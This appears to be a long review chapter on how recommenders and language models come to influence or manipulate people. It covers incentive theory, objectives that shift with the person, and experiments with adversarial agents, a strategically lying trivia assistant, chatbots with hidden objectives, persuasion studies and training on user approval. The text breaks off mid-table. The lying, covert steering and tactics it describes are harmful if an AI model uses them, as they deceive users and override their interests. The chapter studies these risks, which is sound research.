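Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its effect on that variable makes a difference to its reward. They define this with a thought experiment. Keep the articles that the reader actually sees, but give her the tastes that some other choice of articles would have produced. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some such swap changes the expected reward:

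$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, $X$ is the variable in question, $X_d$ is the value $X$ would take if the agent had chosen $d$, $o$ is what the agent observes before deciding, and $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy. On day 20, the steered reader clicks on angry stories 0.8 times a day. If local reports had shaped her tastes instead, she would click on the same stories 0.3 times a day. The difference of 0.5 is due entirely to her changed tastes.

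Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this kind of incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward, so an engineer can check for it without knowing any of the numbers. A side effect that doesn't influence the reward creates no such incentive. For example, if the stories also keep the reader awake, but her sleep doesn't affect her clicks, the recommender has no incentive to keep her awake, though it may still do so.

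The path has to start from the agent's own decision. The recommender would earn more if the reader had loved angry politics before she installed the app, but it can't change her past. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for overstating an agent's incentives by including events the agent could not feasibly bring about.

### What the diagram leaves out

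A path in the diagram shows that the agent could gain from influencing someone, but not that it is able to do so. The news app's diagram would look the same if ten days of angry stories raised the reader's clicks to only 0.51 a day. The recommender would then need another 200 days to recover its 2 lost clicks, and the reader might well have deleted the app by then. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. Their theorem shows only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create the incentive, and the real numbers may not.

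In 2023 Carroll and colleagues noted that a system's incentive to manipulate people depends on how much power it has over them. If its outputs have little effect, trying to change people is unlikely to be worth the effort. A system that could gain from influencing people may also never learn how, because it has too little data or its training ends too soon.

The diagram is also only as accurate as the engineer's knowledge of causes. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether to group the reader's anger with her beliefs, group it with her preferences or give it a node of its own. If the diagram omits the arrow from articles to tastes, it will show no incentive to change her tastes, even if the articles change them every day.

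### Incentives hidden from the learner

The recommender that plans one day ahead could get 19 clicks instead of 15, but it never learns to do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve the learner's performance but the learner would not learn it even with unlimited training. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. For example, a program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making its users more predictable or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

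Krueger and colleagues studied what would reveal a hidden incentive. In one test, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised its score by half a point in the current round but lowered its score by a full point in the next. They trained it to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should always have defected, and ordinary learners almost always did.

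They then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Many of the learners then cooperated, giving up points now for points later. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. The individual learners still ignored the future, but the replacement step favoured those that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

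Some learners cooperated even when replacement happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation tends to coincide with good scores. A simple learner with no population made a similar mistake, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

A news company could reproduce this by accident if it ran 20 slightly different versions of its one-day recommender and, at the end of each month, replaced the versions that got the fewest clicks with copies of those that got the most. Suppose one version happens to overrate angry stories. It does badly for ten days but ends the month with 19 clicks per reader, against 15 for the others, so the company copies it. Although no version plans more than a day ahead, the monthly comparison has the same effect as planning 30 days ahead.

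Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing people a topic increased their interest in it, and people who disliked the top article used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that weak learners could not make use of the incentive. The researchers assumed that users' interests could change, so the simulation doesn't measure how easily real readers' interests change. It shows that a different training method can make a recommender change users' interests more, even when the measure of success stays the same.

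### Comparing people with who they would have become

A test for changed tastes, like the test for harm, needs a baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose making the comparison before the recommender goes live. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under the new recommender. As one baseline, they simulate the same users under a recommender that picks items at random.

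Their measure scores the items that users choose under the new recommender twice, once by the users' current preferences and once by their baseline preferences. A large gap between the two scores is a warning. In the news app, suppose that the reader's tastes change only because of steering, at the end of day ten. The angry stories are then worth 0.8 clicks a day by her new tastes and 0.3 by her old ones, a gap of 10 clicks over the last 20 days. If the company deducts more than 0.4 points for each click of this gap, steering scores less than 15 and is no longer the better strategy.

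Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed their preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way. On the measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for the gap. The method depends on knowing how preferences lead to choices, and it can penalise harmless changes because they differ from the baseline.

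### Whose values should count?

A baseline shows how far someone has moved, but not whether the move was bad. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning can't even express the question, because it assumes one fixed reward function. In their version, the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, is part of the situation that the agent's actions can change:

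$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first expression gives the probability of the next world state $s$ and the person's next state $\theta$ after the agent takes action $a$. The second is the reward for that step as someone in state $\theta$ would judge it. The same step can therefore have a different reward after the person changes.

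In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates being shown one at −100 before he believes in them and +100 afterwards. If the system scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one. From the third step onwards, converting him has given it a higher total score than leaving him alone would have.

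We can't decide from the numbers alone whether Bob's original values or his later ones should count. Suppose the system encourages him to exercise instead, and he hates it at first but loves it once he is fit. The numbers could be the same, but many people would then favour his later values.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing, and find a serious drawback in each:

| Values used to score each step | Drawback |
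|---|---|
| Those the person has at that moment | It can pay to move people towards values that are easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Only the changed person's view counts, so it can pay to change them at once |
| Those the person had at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system gives up on helping people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
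| Those of the moment, provided that the system leaves the course of the person's values unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays immediately is still attractive, and the system is less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| All the values the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

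Recommenders that learn from clicks over time resemble the first option, and language models trained on thumbs-up ratings come closer to the second.

A system that scores everything by a person's original values can still have a reason to change those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is unhappy at every step. It changes his values because living the life he originally wanted changes them.

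Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly what people prefer and how their preferences will change. Real systems have to estimate both, but better estimates would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose values count.

### Three ways a goal can diverge

The news app's designers could have made a mistake when they wrote down its goal. Perhaps they wanted well-informed readers but chose clicks as a convenient substitute. The recommender would then have learned to get clicks, even when that didn't inform readers.

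An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Suppose a tutoring program earns reward for its pupils' exam marks, and the pupils in its training data who felt confident also did well. It might learn to raise confidence instead of knowledge, just as the agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys. If it then taught a class of weak pupils, it might tell them they had mastered fractions when they hadn't. It would have earned less reward for this during training if the training data had included such pupils.

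In a third kind of divergence, the goal suits the operator but not the users or the rest of society. The news company may want clicks because clicks sell advertising. Its designers correctly specified that goal and the recommender correctly learned it, but the goal still conflicts with what the reader values.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what users can do when a platform aims to maximise their time on it but they want something else. In his model, a user's deliberate side decides whether to open an item, but her impulsive side decides how long she stays. Suppose she watches a tempting video for 40 minutes and a useful one for 10. If she always opens useful videos, she must refuse more than three-quarters of the tempting ones before the platform does better by offering useful ones. Each time she refuses, she gives up whatever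 she would have enjoyed, and the benefit comes later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, while the platform's goal prevails for the rest.

A user would need much less foresight if she could press a button that only signals that she doesn't want this kind of item, because she could send the signal without giving up the item. The signal would be credible because pressing the button takes some effort. Shirali's results are theoretical, and they assume that the platform can work out users' strategies from its data. They also assume that the user's interests don't change during a session, so a platform can profit from an impulse she already has without giving her a new one.

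Misalignment and misuse overlap in this third divergence. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a common definition on which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. By that definition, the recommender that maximises clicks is aligned with its company and misaligned with its reader. The reader sees the same stories whether the company chose clicks by mistake or on purpose. But a company that made a mistake has a reason to correct it, while one that profits from the clicks has a reason not to look for a problem.

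Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider much more powerful, hypothetical systems that surpass people at every kind of intellectual work. They argue that a misaligned system might disempower humanity, but that an aligned one would give its operators enormous power, which they could use to manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. Operators can't rely on a misaligned system to carry out such a plan, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They regard this as a trade-off that depends on circumstances, not an inescapable dilemma, and think good governance in particular could reduce the risk of misuse.

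### Shorter planning horizons

Steering the news reader increases reward only for a recommender that plans at least 17 days ahead, so a shorter horizon would remove the incentive. A short-sighted agent can also learn fewer kinds of influence, since it can't practise any that take longer than its horizon. Conversely, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon creates the incentive in simple worlds where an agent can permanently change a person's values. This holds if the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the agent could get without it. The news app meets this condition, because the average is 0.8 after the change and at most 0.5 without it.

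A short horizon can also encourage harmful influence because the agent ignores later losses. Another reader might click on honest headlines 0.5 times a day. Misleading headlines would get 0.7 clicks on the first day, but they would disappoint him, and afterwards he would click 0.4 times a day if shown misleading headlines and 0.3 if shown honest ones. An agent that plans one day ahead would choose misleading headlines every time and end a 30-day month with 12.3 clicks instead of 15. An agent with a longer horizon would take the later drop in clicks into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

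Designers may also find it hard to keep a system short-sighted, as the population experiments showed. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in their simple tests but failed in the simulated news service.

A short planning horizon makes an agent a poor teacher. A tutor that plans only one lesson ahead has no reason to set a dull exercise today that will prepare the student for algebra next month. A therapist with the same horizon would avoid painful conversations whose benefits come later.

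### Objectives that ignore the path

Designers can change what the agent is rewarded for without changing its horizon. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. In the news app, angry stories would then earn 0.3 points a day for the whole month, because the prediction would be based on how often the reader would have clicked on them before her preferences changed. Steering her would earn 9 points in total, compared with 15 for serving her original taste. The recommender would still be rewarded for showing her things she likes, but would no longer gain from changing her preferences.

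The model has to predict the original reader's clicks. If the company keeps retraining it on her latest clicks, the model will learn the effects of earlier stories, and the incentive to manipulate her can return. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post by itself.

Farquhar and co-authors proposed a related approach, path-specific objectives, in 2022. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, designers pick out a "delicate state", such as a person's moods or beliefs, that the agent should have no incentive to change, and specify how that state would develop naturally. The agent then learns as if its actions had no effect on it. This hides the incentive but doesn't remove the influence, so the agent can still change someone by accident. Krueger and colleagues think hiding the incentive is often better than rewarding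 an agent for keeping people the same, because good arguments and evidence should be able to change them. But the agent also ignores any harm it does by changing the delicate state.

Removing an AI's incentive to change people does the most harm when the AI is meant to help them change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a man called Charlie wanted at the start. If he approved of unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, an AI tutor that isn't rewarded for changing what a pupil knows or cares about has no reason to teach.

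Holding people to their old values can also do harm when circumstances change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. The estimate moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the user's present values at each step. The assistant pulls the user back towards its estimate with strength $\alpha$, while experience pulls the user towards the values that suit present conditions with strength $w$. If those conditions drift at a steady speed $v$, and we leave out chance and the influence of friends, the user ends up trailing behind them by

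$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Tomašev and colleagues model an assistant that pulls people towards their past values. If the pull is four times the assistant's learning rate, the user lags five times as far behind as someone without an assistant. People in the model use the assistant more when it agrees with them, so both can fall behind changes in the world while the user trusts the assistant completely. They conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change. Because they assume the pull exists, the model can show what would follow from it but not how strong it is in reality.

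### Limits relative to a baseline

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change people and propose limiting how much. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a reference policy $\pi_0$. If $\Delta(t)$ is the distance between the two at time $t$, the policy must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t$$

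$B$ limits the total influence. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to restrict the speed of change, but as written it restricts how far the person may be from the baseline at any one time.

Suppose the news app rates a reader's interest in angry politics from 0 to 10, and that interest would stay at 0 without the recommender. Raising it to 10 for three days uses 30 units of the budget, and so does raising it to 1 for 30 days. A cap of 5 on the daily distance would rule out the first but allow the second. The sum also counts a lasting change every day it persists, so a tutor who gives a pupil a permanent love of mathematics uses more of the budget than one whose lessons wear off in a week. Because the formula compares averages, a policy that is equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right could score zero.

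The effect of limiting a system's influence depends heavily on the baseline used to measure it. For many systems the baseline could be minimal intervention, which suits the aim of limiting manipulation. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this is inadequate where people are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. A patient's recovery counts as influence when compared with no intervention, so a strict limit would stop the treatment halfway. In education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. A program could then change its pupils about as much as a tutor would, but the limit would also hold back a program that taught better than any tutor.

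Kanwal and Tran have not tested their framework. They leave open how to measure the distance, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use. The news company earns more when its readers change, and it would make all three decisions unless a regulator or the users had a say.

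## How well can AI systems find and use weaknesses in human choice?

An influence incentive matters only if the agent can find an influence that works. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) was an early demonstration that a program can find one without being told what mistakes people make.

For each of three simple games, the experimenters trained a neural network to predict a player's next choice from the choices and results so far, using records of people playing when nobody was trying to steer them. They then fixed the network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against it, rewarding the adversary whenever the simulated player did what the experimenters wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people. In two of the three games, the prediction network processed each person's choices and passed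 a summary to the adversary, which used it to decide what the person would see next.

The adversary practised on simulated players because training took hundreds of thousands of steps, and real people are too slow for that. The only human data it needed for training was therefore an ordinary record of how people behave. A company that keeps such records could, in principle, train an adversary without experimenting on its customers. The simulation's predictions may become unreliable, though, if the adversary pushes people into situations the records don't cover.

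### Rewards where nobody looks

In the first game, a person chose between two squares 100 times, and a smiling or sad face showed whether each choice had earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether to put a reward behind the left square, the right square, both or neither. Its task was to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to put exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the whole game, so it couldn't put more behind the target. The 157 people who played against it still chose the target 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with 50%, the rate one might expect from equal rewards, but did not measure that baseline in a control group.

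The adversary got round the limit by placing the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it. In simulated games, it usually began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled there, the adversary put rewards unseen behind the other square and rewarded the target only now and then, to save the rest for later. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back. The adversary learned to put a reward behind the other square just after such a visit, when the player was unlikely to return.

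Suppose each of two squares has 25 rewards spread over 100 trials, and a player picks the target square 70 times. If the rewards were scattered at random, the player would find one on about 25% of visits to either square. Now suppose that on 50 of the trials the player is 90% likely to pick the target, and the adversary puts all the rewards on those trials. The player will find rewards on about 32% of visits to the target (22.5 of 70) and 8% of visits to the other square (2.5 of 30). A player who learns from experience would conclude that the target is about four times as good.

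The adversary misled the players by controlling which faces they saw, although every face they saw was accurate. A player can't easily discover this, because the game never reveals what was behind the square they didn't choose.

An adversary that had found the weaknesses of one kind of learner lost most of its advantage against another. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it got the algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time. The adversary trained on human data reached only 55% against the same algorithm, and the one trained on Q-learning reached 58% against simulated people.

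### Timing and trust

The second experiment tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes in quick succession. They had to press the space bar for a common shape, which appeared 90% of the time, and hold back for a rare one. This adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about the person playing. It spread the rare shapes over the whole task but put more of them towards the end, where people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. The 139 people who saw this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so it would have left out people the adversary had disrupted most.

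In the third experiment, people played ten rounds of an investment game with the adversary. In each round, the person, as investor, received 20 units and could send some or all of them to the adversary, as trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The investor needs a third of that amount back to break even, so a 25% repayment is a loss and a 50% repayment is a gain.

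One adversary was rewarded for its own earnings. It repaid generously at first, returning up to 75% when the investor had sent very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. This is exploitation in the game-theoretic sense, because the adversary profited from people's predictable habit of investing more after a good repayment. The language models trained in opponent shaping similarly kept their opponents cooperating before defecting.

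A second adversary earned reward for keeping the two players' total earnings close together. It too repaid generously in the early rounds, because it could not close the gap when investors sent little. An investor who sends 4 of 20 units keeps 16, and the trustee has only 12 even if it returns nothing. If the investor sends 10, the trustee can return a third of the 30 units it receives, leaving each player with 20. Among the 155 people who faced this adversary, the gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random or the profit-seeking trustee.

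Dezfouli and colleagues trained both adversaries with the same method and the same records of human investors. Only the adversaries' reward differed, which determined whether they used what they had learned about people to take their money or to share it fairly. Participants were paid only 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each unit. People might be more careful with their savings, but being careful would not be enough to tell them whether a square they hadn't chosen held a reward.

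### Predicting who can be steered

In *Attractor Inversion*, an abstract on the 2026 website of the machine-learning conference ICML, George, Iyer and colleagues try to explain how such an adversary influences a person over time. They analyse the same two kinds of task, the choice between two options and the test of self-control, using a much smaller prediction network whose behaviour they can plot.

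If the same event keeps happening, such as a choice that earns nothing, the network's preference eventually settles at a fixed value. George and colleagues report that in the two-option task this value went from −0.24 to +1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing one of the options, as the units suggest, the chance of choosing it after a long run of failures rose from about 44% to 75%. The researchers propose that auditors could look for such changes in records of users' behaviour to detect companies that covertly use rewards to steer people.

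The researchers also claim to predict who is susceptible before any steering begins. People with almost no preference at the start were the most resistant, and the correlation between starting preference and susceptibility was −0.60. That correlation could be partly an artefact. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting preference, a strong negative correlation would appear even if the adversary brought everyone to the same point. It is also unclear from the abstract whose choices the researchers analysed, so the claim needs checking before anyone uses it to sort people by risk.

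### Misleading a team

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a group would catch a bad adviser. In the study, 25 teams of three students each played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and then divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. A team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever was right, so it did best by learning whom to trust.

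For the first ten rounds, the assistant gave correct answers 75% of the time. In the last 15, unknown to the students, it tried to lower their score. The team would lose points if they believed a lie, but lying could also reduce the trust the assistant needed for later lies. It used a model of how the team's trust would change to decide when lying was worthwhile. When it lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the mistaken student with the best record so far, which made the answer look more credible.

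Musaffar and colleagues built two versions. One used a formula from psychology, in which trust depends on how many successes and failures people have seen. The other used a neural network trained on data from the game. Scores fell under both, but the drop was statistically significant only with the neural network (p < 0.01). With the formula, it could plausibly have been chance (p = 0.12). Here again, using a model learned from data worked better than using a theory of how people ought to behave.

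Under the neural network's attack, the teams gave fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers, but they didn't learn to rely more on their best player. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that by agreeing with that player's wrong answers, the assistant may have made the teams trust both of them less. The attack needs prompt feedback about who was right, which trivia provides but most real decisions don't.

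The experiment compared each team's later rounds with its first ten. No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so tiredness or harder questions could have caused some of the fall. The two attacks differed significantly (p < 0.05), which makes it less likely that these factors caused all of it.

Musaffar and colleagues also gave the game records to several language models and asked them to assign the points. The models did about as well as the students, and the attack lowered the models' scores too. Scores fell most for the two models that reasoned at length before answering, partly because they had scored highest in the honest rounds, which left more room for a drop. Adding a language model to check the assistant would therefore not have been a reliable defence.

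### Steering people towards better play

A program can also use people's habits to help them. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. The agents learned only from recordings of people playing together. None of the recordings showed one player successfully steering the other in the way the new tasks required.

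The agents had to learn how to influence people by combining fragments of different recordings. In one recording, a player might change their mind and put a plate down on a counter. In another, a player might pick up a plate because it was close by. An agent that connects the two can learn that putting a plate near its partner may get the partner to serve the soup, even though neither recorded player was trying to influence anyone in this way.

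Hong and colleagues also wanted the influence to last. An agent might block its partner's way to the onions for long enough that the partner gives up on them and uses only tomatoes. It should then stop, since further blocking would waste time. The agent keeps an estimate of its partner's current strategy and uses it to choose its actions. Hong and colleagues report that their agents steered people towards better play, including in tasks that the recordings didn't cover.

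"Better" here means a higher score under rules that the experimenters had changed. In one task, for example, soups made only from tomatoes were worth double, so a partner who treated all soups as equal would play badly. The agent uses the same methods that a hostile agent might use. It arranges what the partner can reach, obstructs what it wants the partner to avoid, and does not explain its actions. A partner who also wants a high score would probably not mind, but one who prefers making onion soup might.

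### Assistants with hidden objectives

Language models can influence people by talking to them, without first training on records of the particular task. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 people. Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either about money, such as what to buy, or about emotions, such as how to handle a conflict. Each situation offered one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant.

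Some participants talked to a neutral assistant instructed to serve their interests. Others talked to one with a hidden objective to move them towards a particular harmful option. A third group talked to an assistant with the same kind of objective and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Situation and assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
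|---|---|---|---|
| Money, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Money, hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Money, hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Emotions, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 2.5% |
| Emotions, hidden objective | 42.3% | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Emotions, hidden objective and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 9.7% |

The paper reports two figures in the first column inconsistently. For the money situations, its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the hidden objective, but its results section gives 28.3% and 61.4%. The difference between the groups is large in both versions.

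Adding the list of tactics barely raised the rate of harmful switches, and more people became suspicious in the money situations. The model could evidently influence people about as well with only the objective. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the money situations, 87% said this of the assistant with only a hidden objective, compared with 98% for the neutral assistant.

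The comparison overstates the effect of manipulation alone, because the neutral assistant gave helpful advice. People with a manipulative assistant lost that good advice as well as receiving bad advice, and no group chose without an assistant. The situations were also imaginary, so bad choices had no real consequences. Sabour and colleagues measured the effect straight after the conversation and then told everyone the truth, which was ethical but meant they could not find out how long the influence would have lasted.

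Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether warnings during a conversation could protect people from a manipulative chatbot. They asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, explaining that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could click to see the wording, the tactic and its possible motive. The beliefs of participants who received these warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of those who did not.

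This was a test of perfect detection, since the labels came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. A real protective tool would have only the text. When Smith and colleagues tried judging replies from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately about which ones were manipulative, and a language model hardly agreed with either reader. Some of the effect may also have come from people learning that they should be suspicious, which a much cruder warning might achieve.

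### Persuasion against human experts

When an AI system with a hidden objective causes a bad outcome, we can't tell from that alone whether the system is unusually good at influence or people are easy to influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by having AI systems and people compete at the same task. Its four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

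| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved people, compared with the control | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for coaching. They practised against the AI system, read its instructions and reviewed what it would have written in their place in their own conversations. AI still beat them by 4.1 points. No individual persuader scored above the AI average by more than chance would explain.

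The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, the more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds. The experiment's rules slowed the human persuaders a little, since they could not paste in prepared text.

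The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade people by providing information, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People suspected accurate persuaders of making things up almost as often as they suspected inaccurate ones. An agent rewarded only for changing minds would therefore have no reason to prefer true claims, unless someone checked them.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting 2,888 people donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Most had just discussed the charity with an AI system or a professional canvasser, while a control group of 341 had chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. People who talked to the AI system about the charity gave 21p more on average than the control group, and those who talked to canvassers gave 7p more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity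 for years, but people used to raising money in spoken conversation may lose some of their skill when typing to strangers.

These experiments are also the only ones here with a long follow-up. After 5 to 10 months, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but people may talk to the same assistant every day, and nobody has measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

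### Manipulative tactics and their effects

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in general. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to isolate manipulation, and to measure how often a model attempts it separately from how well it works. They tested their company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments or food supplements.

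In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group of participants talked to no model and read cards that argued for one side. A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and disparaging outsiders. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the replies when the first model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had not.

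One version of the model gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but this made little difference to the outcome. In the policy conversations, both versions changed more opinions than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, with no significant difference between the two. Sabour and colleagues' list of tactics had similarly added little. Some tactics may even backfire, since people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. Disparaging outsiders was associated with more change. These are only correlations, and the model might, for example, have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

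The effects also varied by subject and were strongest for investments, where the model persuaded more people to stake part of a small bonus on their chosen strategy. On food supplements, the version given only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards may have been unusually convincing there because they looked like customer reviews, and that the model's safety training may have made it repetitive. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure, so a company that tested its model on British voters would learn little about how it might affect Indian patients.

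The funds, supplements and campaign groups were invented, and participants could give up at most a bonus of a few pounds. Akbulut and colleagues explain that causing real harm in order to measure it would be unethical. They also measured everything in a single session and then told participants the truth, as Sabour and colleagues had done.

The 8.8% figure is the closest these experiments come to measuring a model's tendency to use such tactics, because nobody had asked for them. But the researchers had given the model a side to argue for and a reason to conceal it. In the other studies, too, the experimenters chose what the agent should get people to do. Those studies found that agents can be good at pursuing such a goal, but did not establish how often a model would acquire one in ordinary training, for example by learning from users' approval.

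## Does training on user approval teach manipulation?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model by rewarding it for approval from simulated users. They did not tell it what to get the users to do. Some of the feedback was gameable, meaning that the model could get approval by harming or misleading the user who gave it.

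### How the training worked

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training. In each round, it held many conversations with simulated users. A second language model then rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. If the second model assigned a 50% chance each to a 6 and an 8, the reply scored 7.

The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method, then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The next round used the updated model, and training continued until the scores stopped rising. Companies could use Kahneman-Tversky Optimization on real ratings, because it does not need anyone to compare two answers to the same question.

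Williams and colleagues built four settings with 28 sub-environments, such as gambling, theft and hotel reservations. A separate model generated roughly 128,000 opening situations, so the model being trained never saw the same one twice and had to learn strategies that worked across situations.

| Setting | What happened in the simulation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
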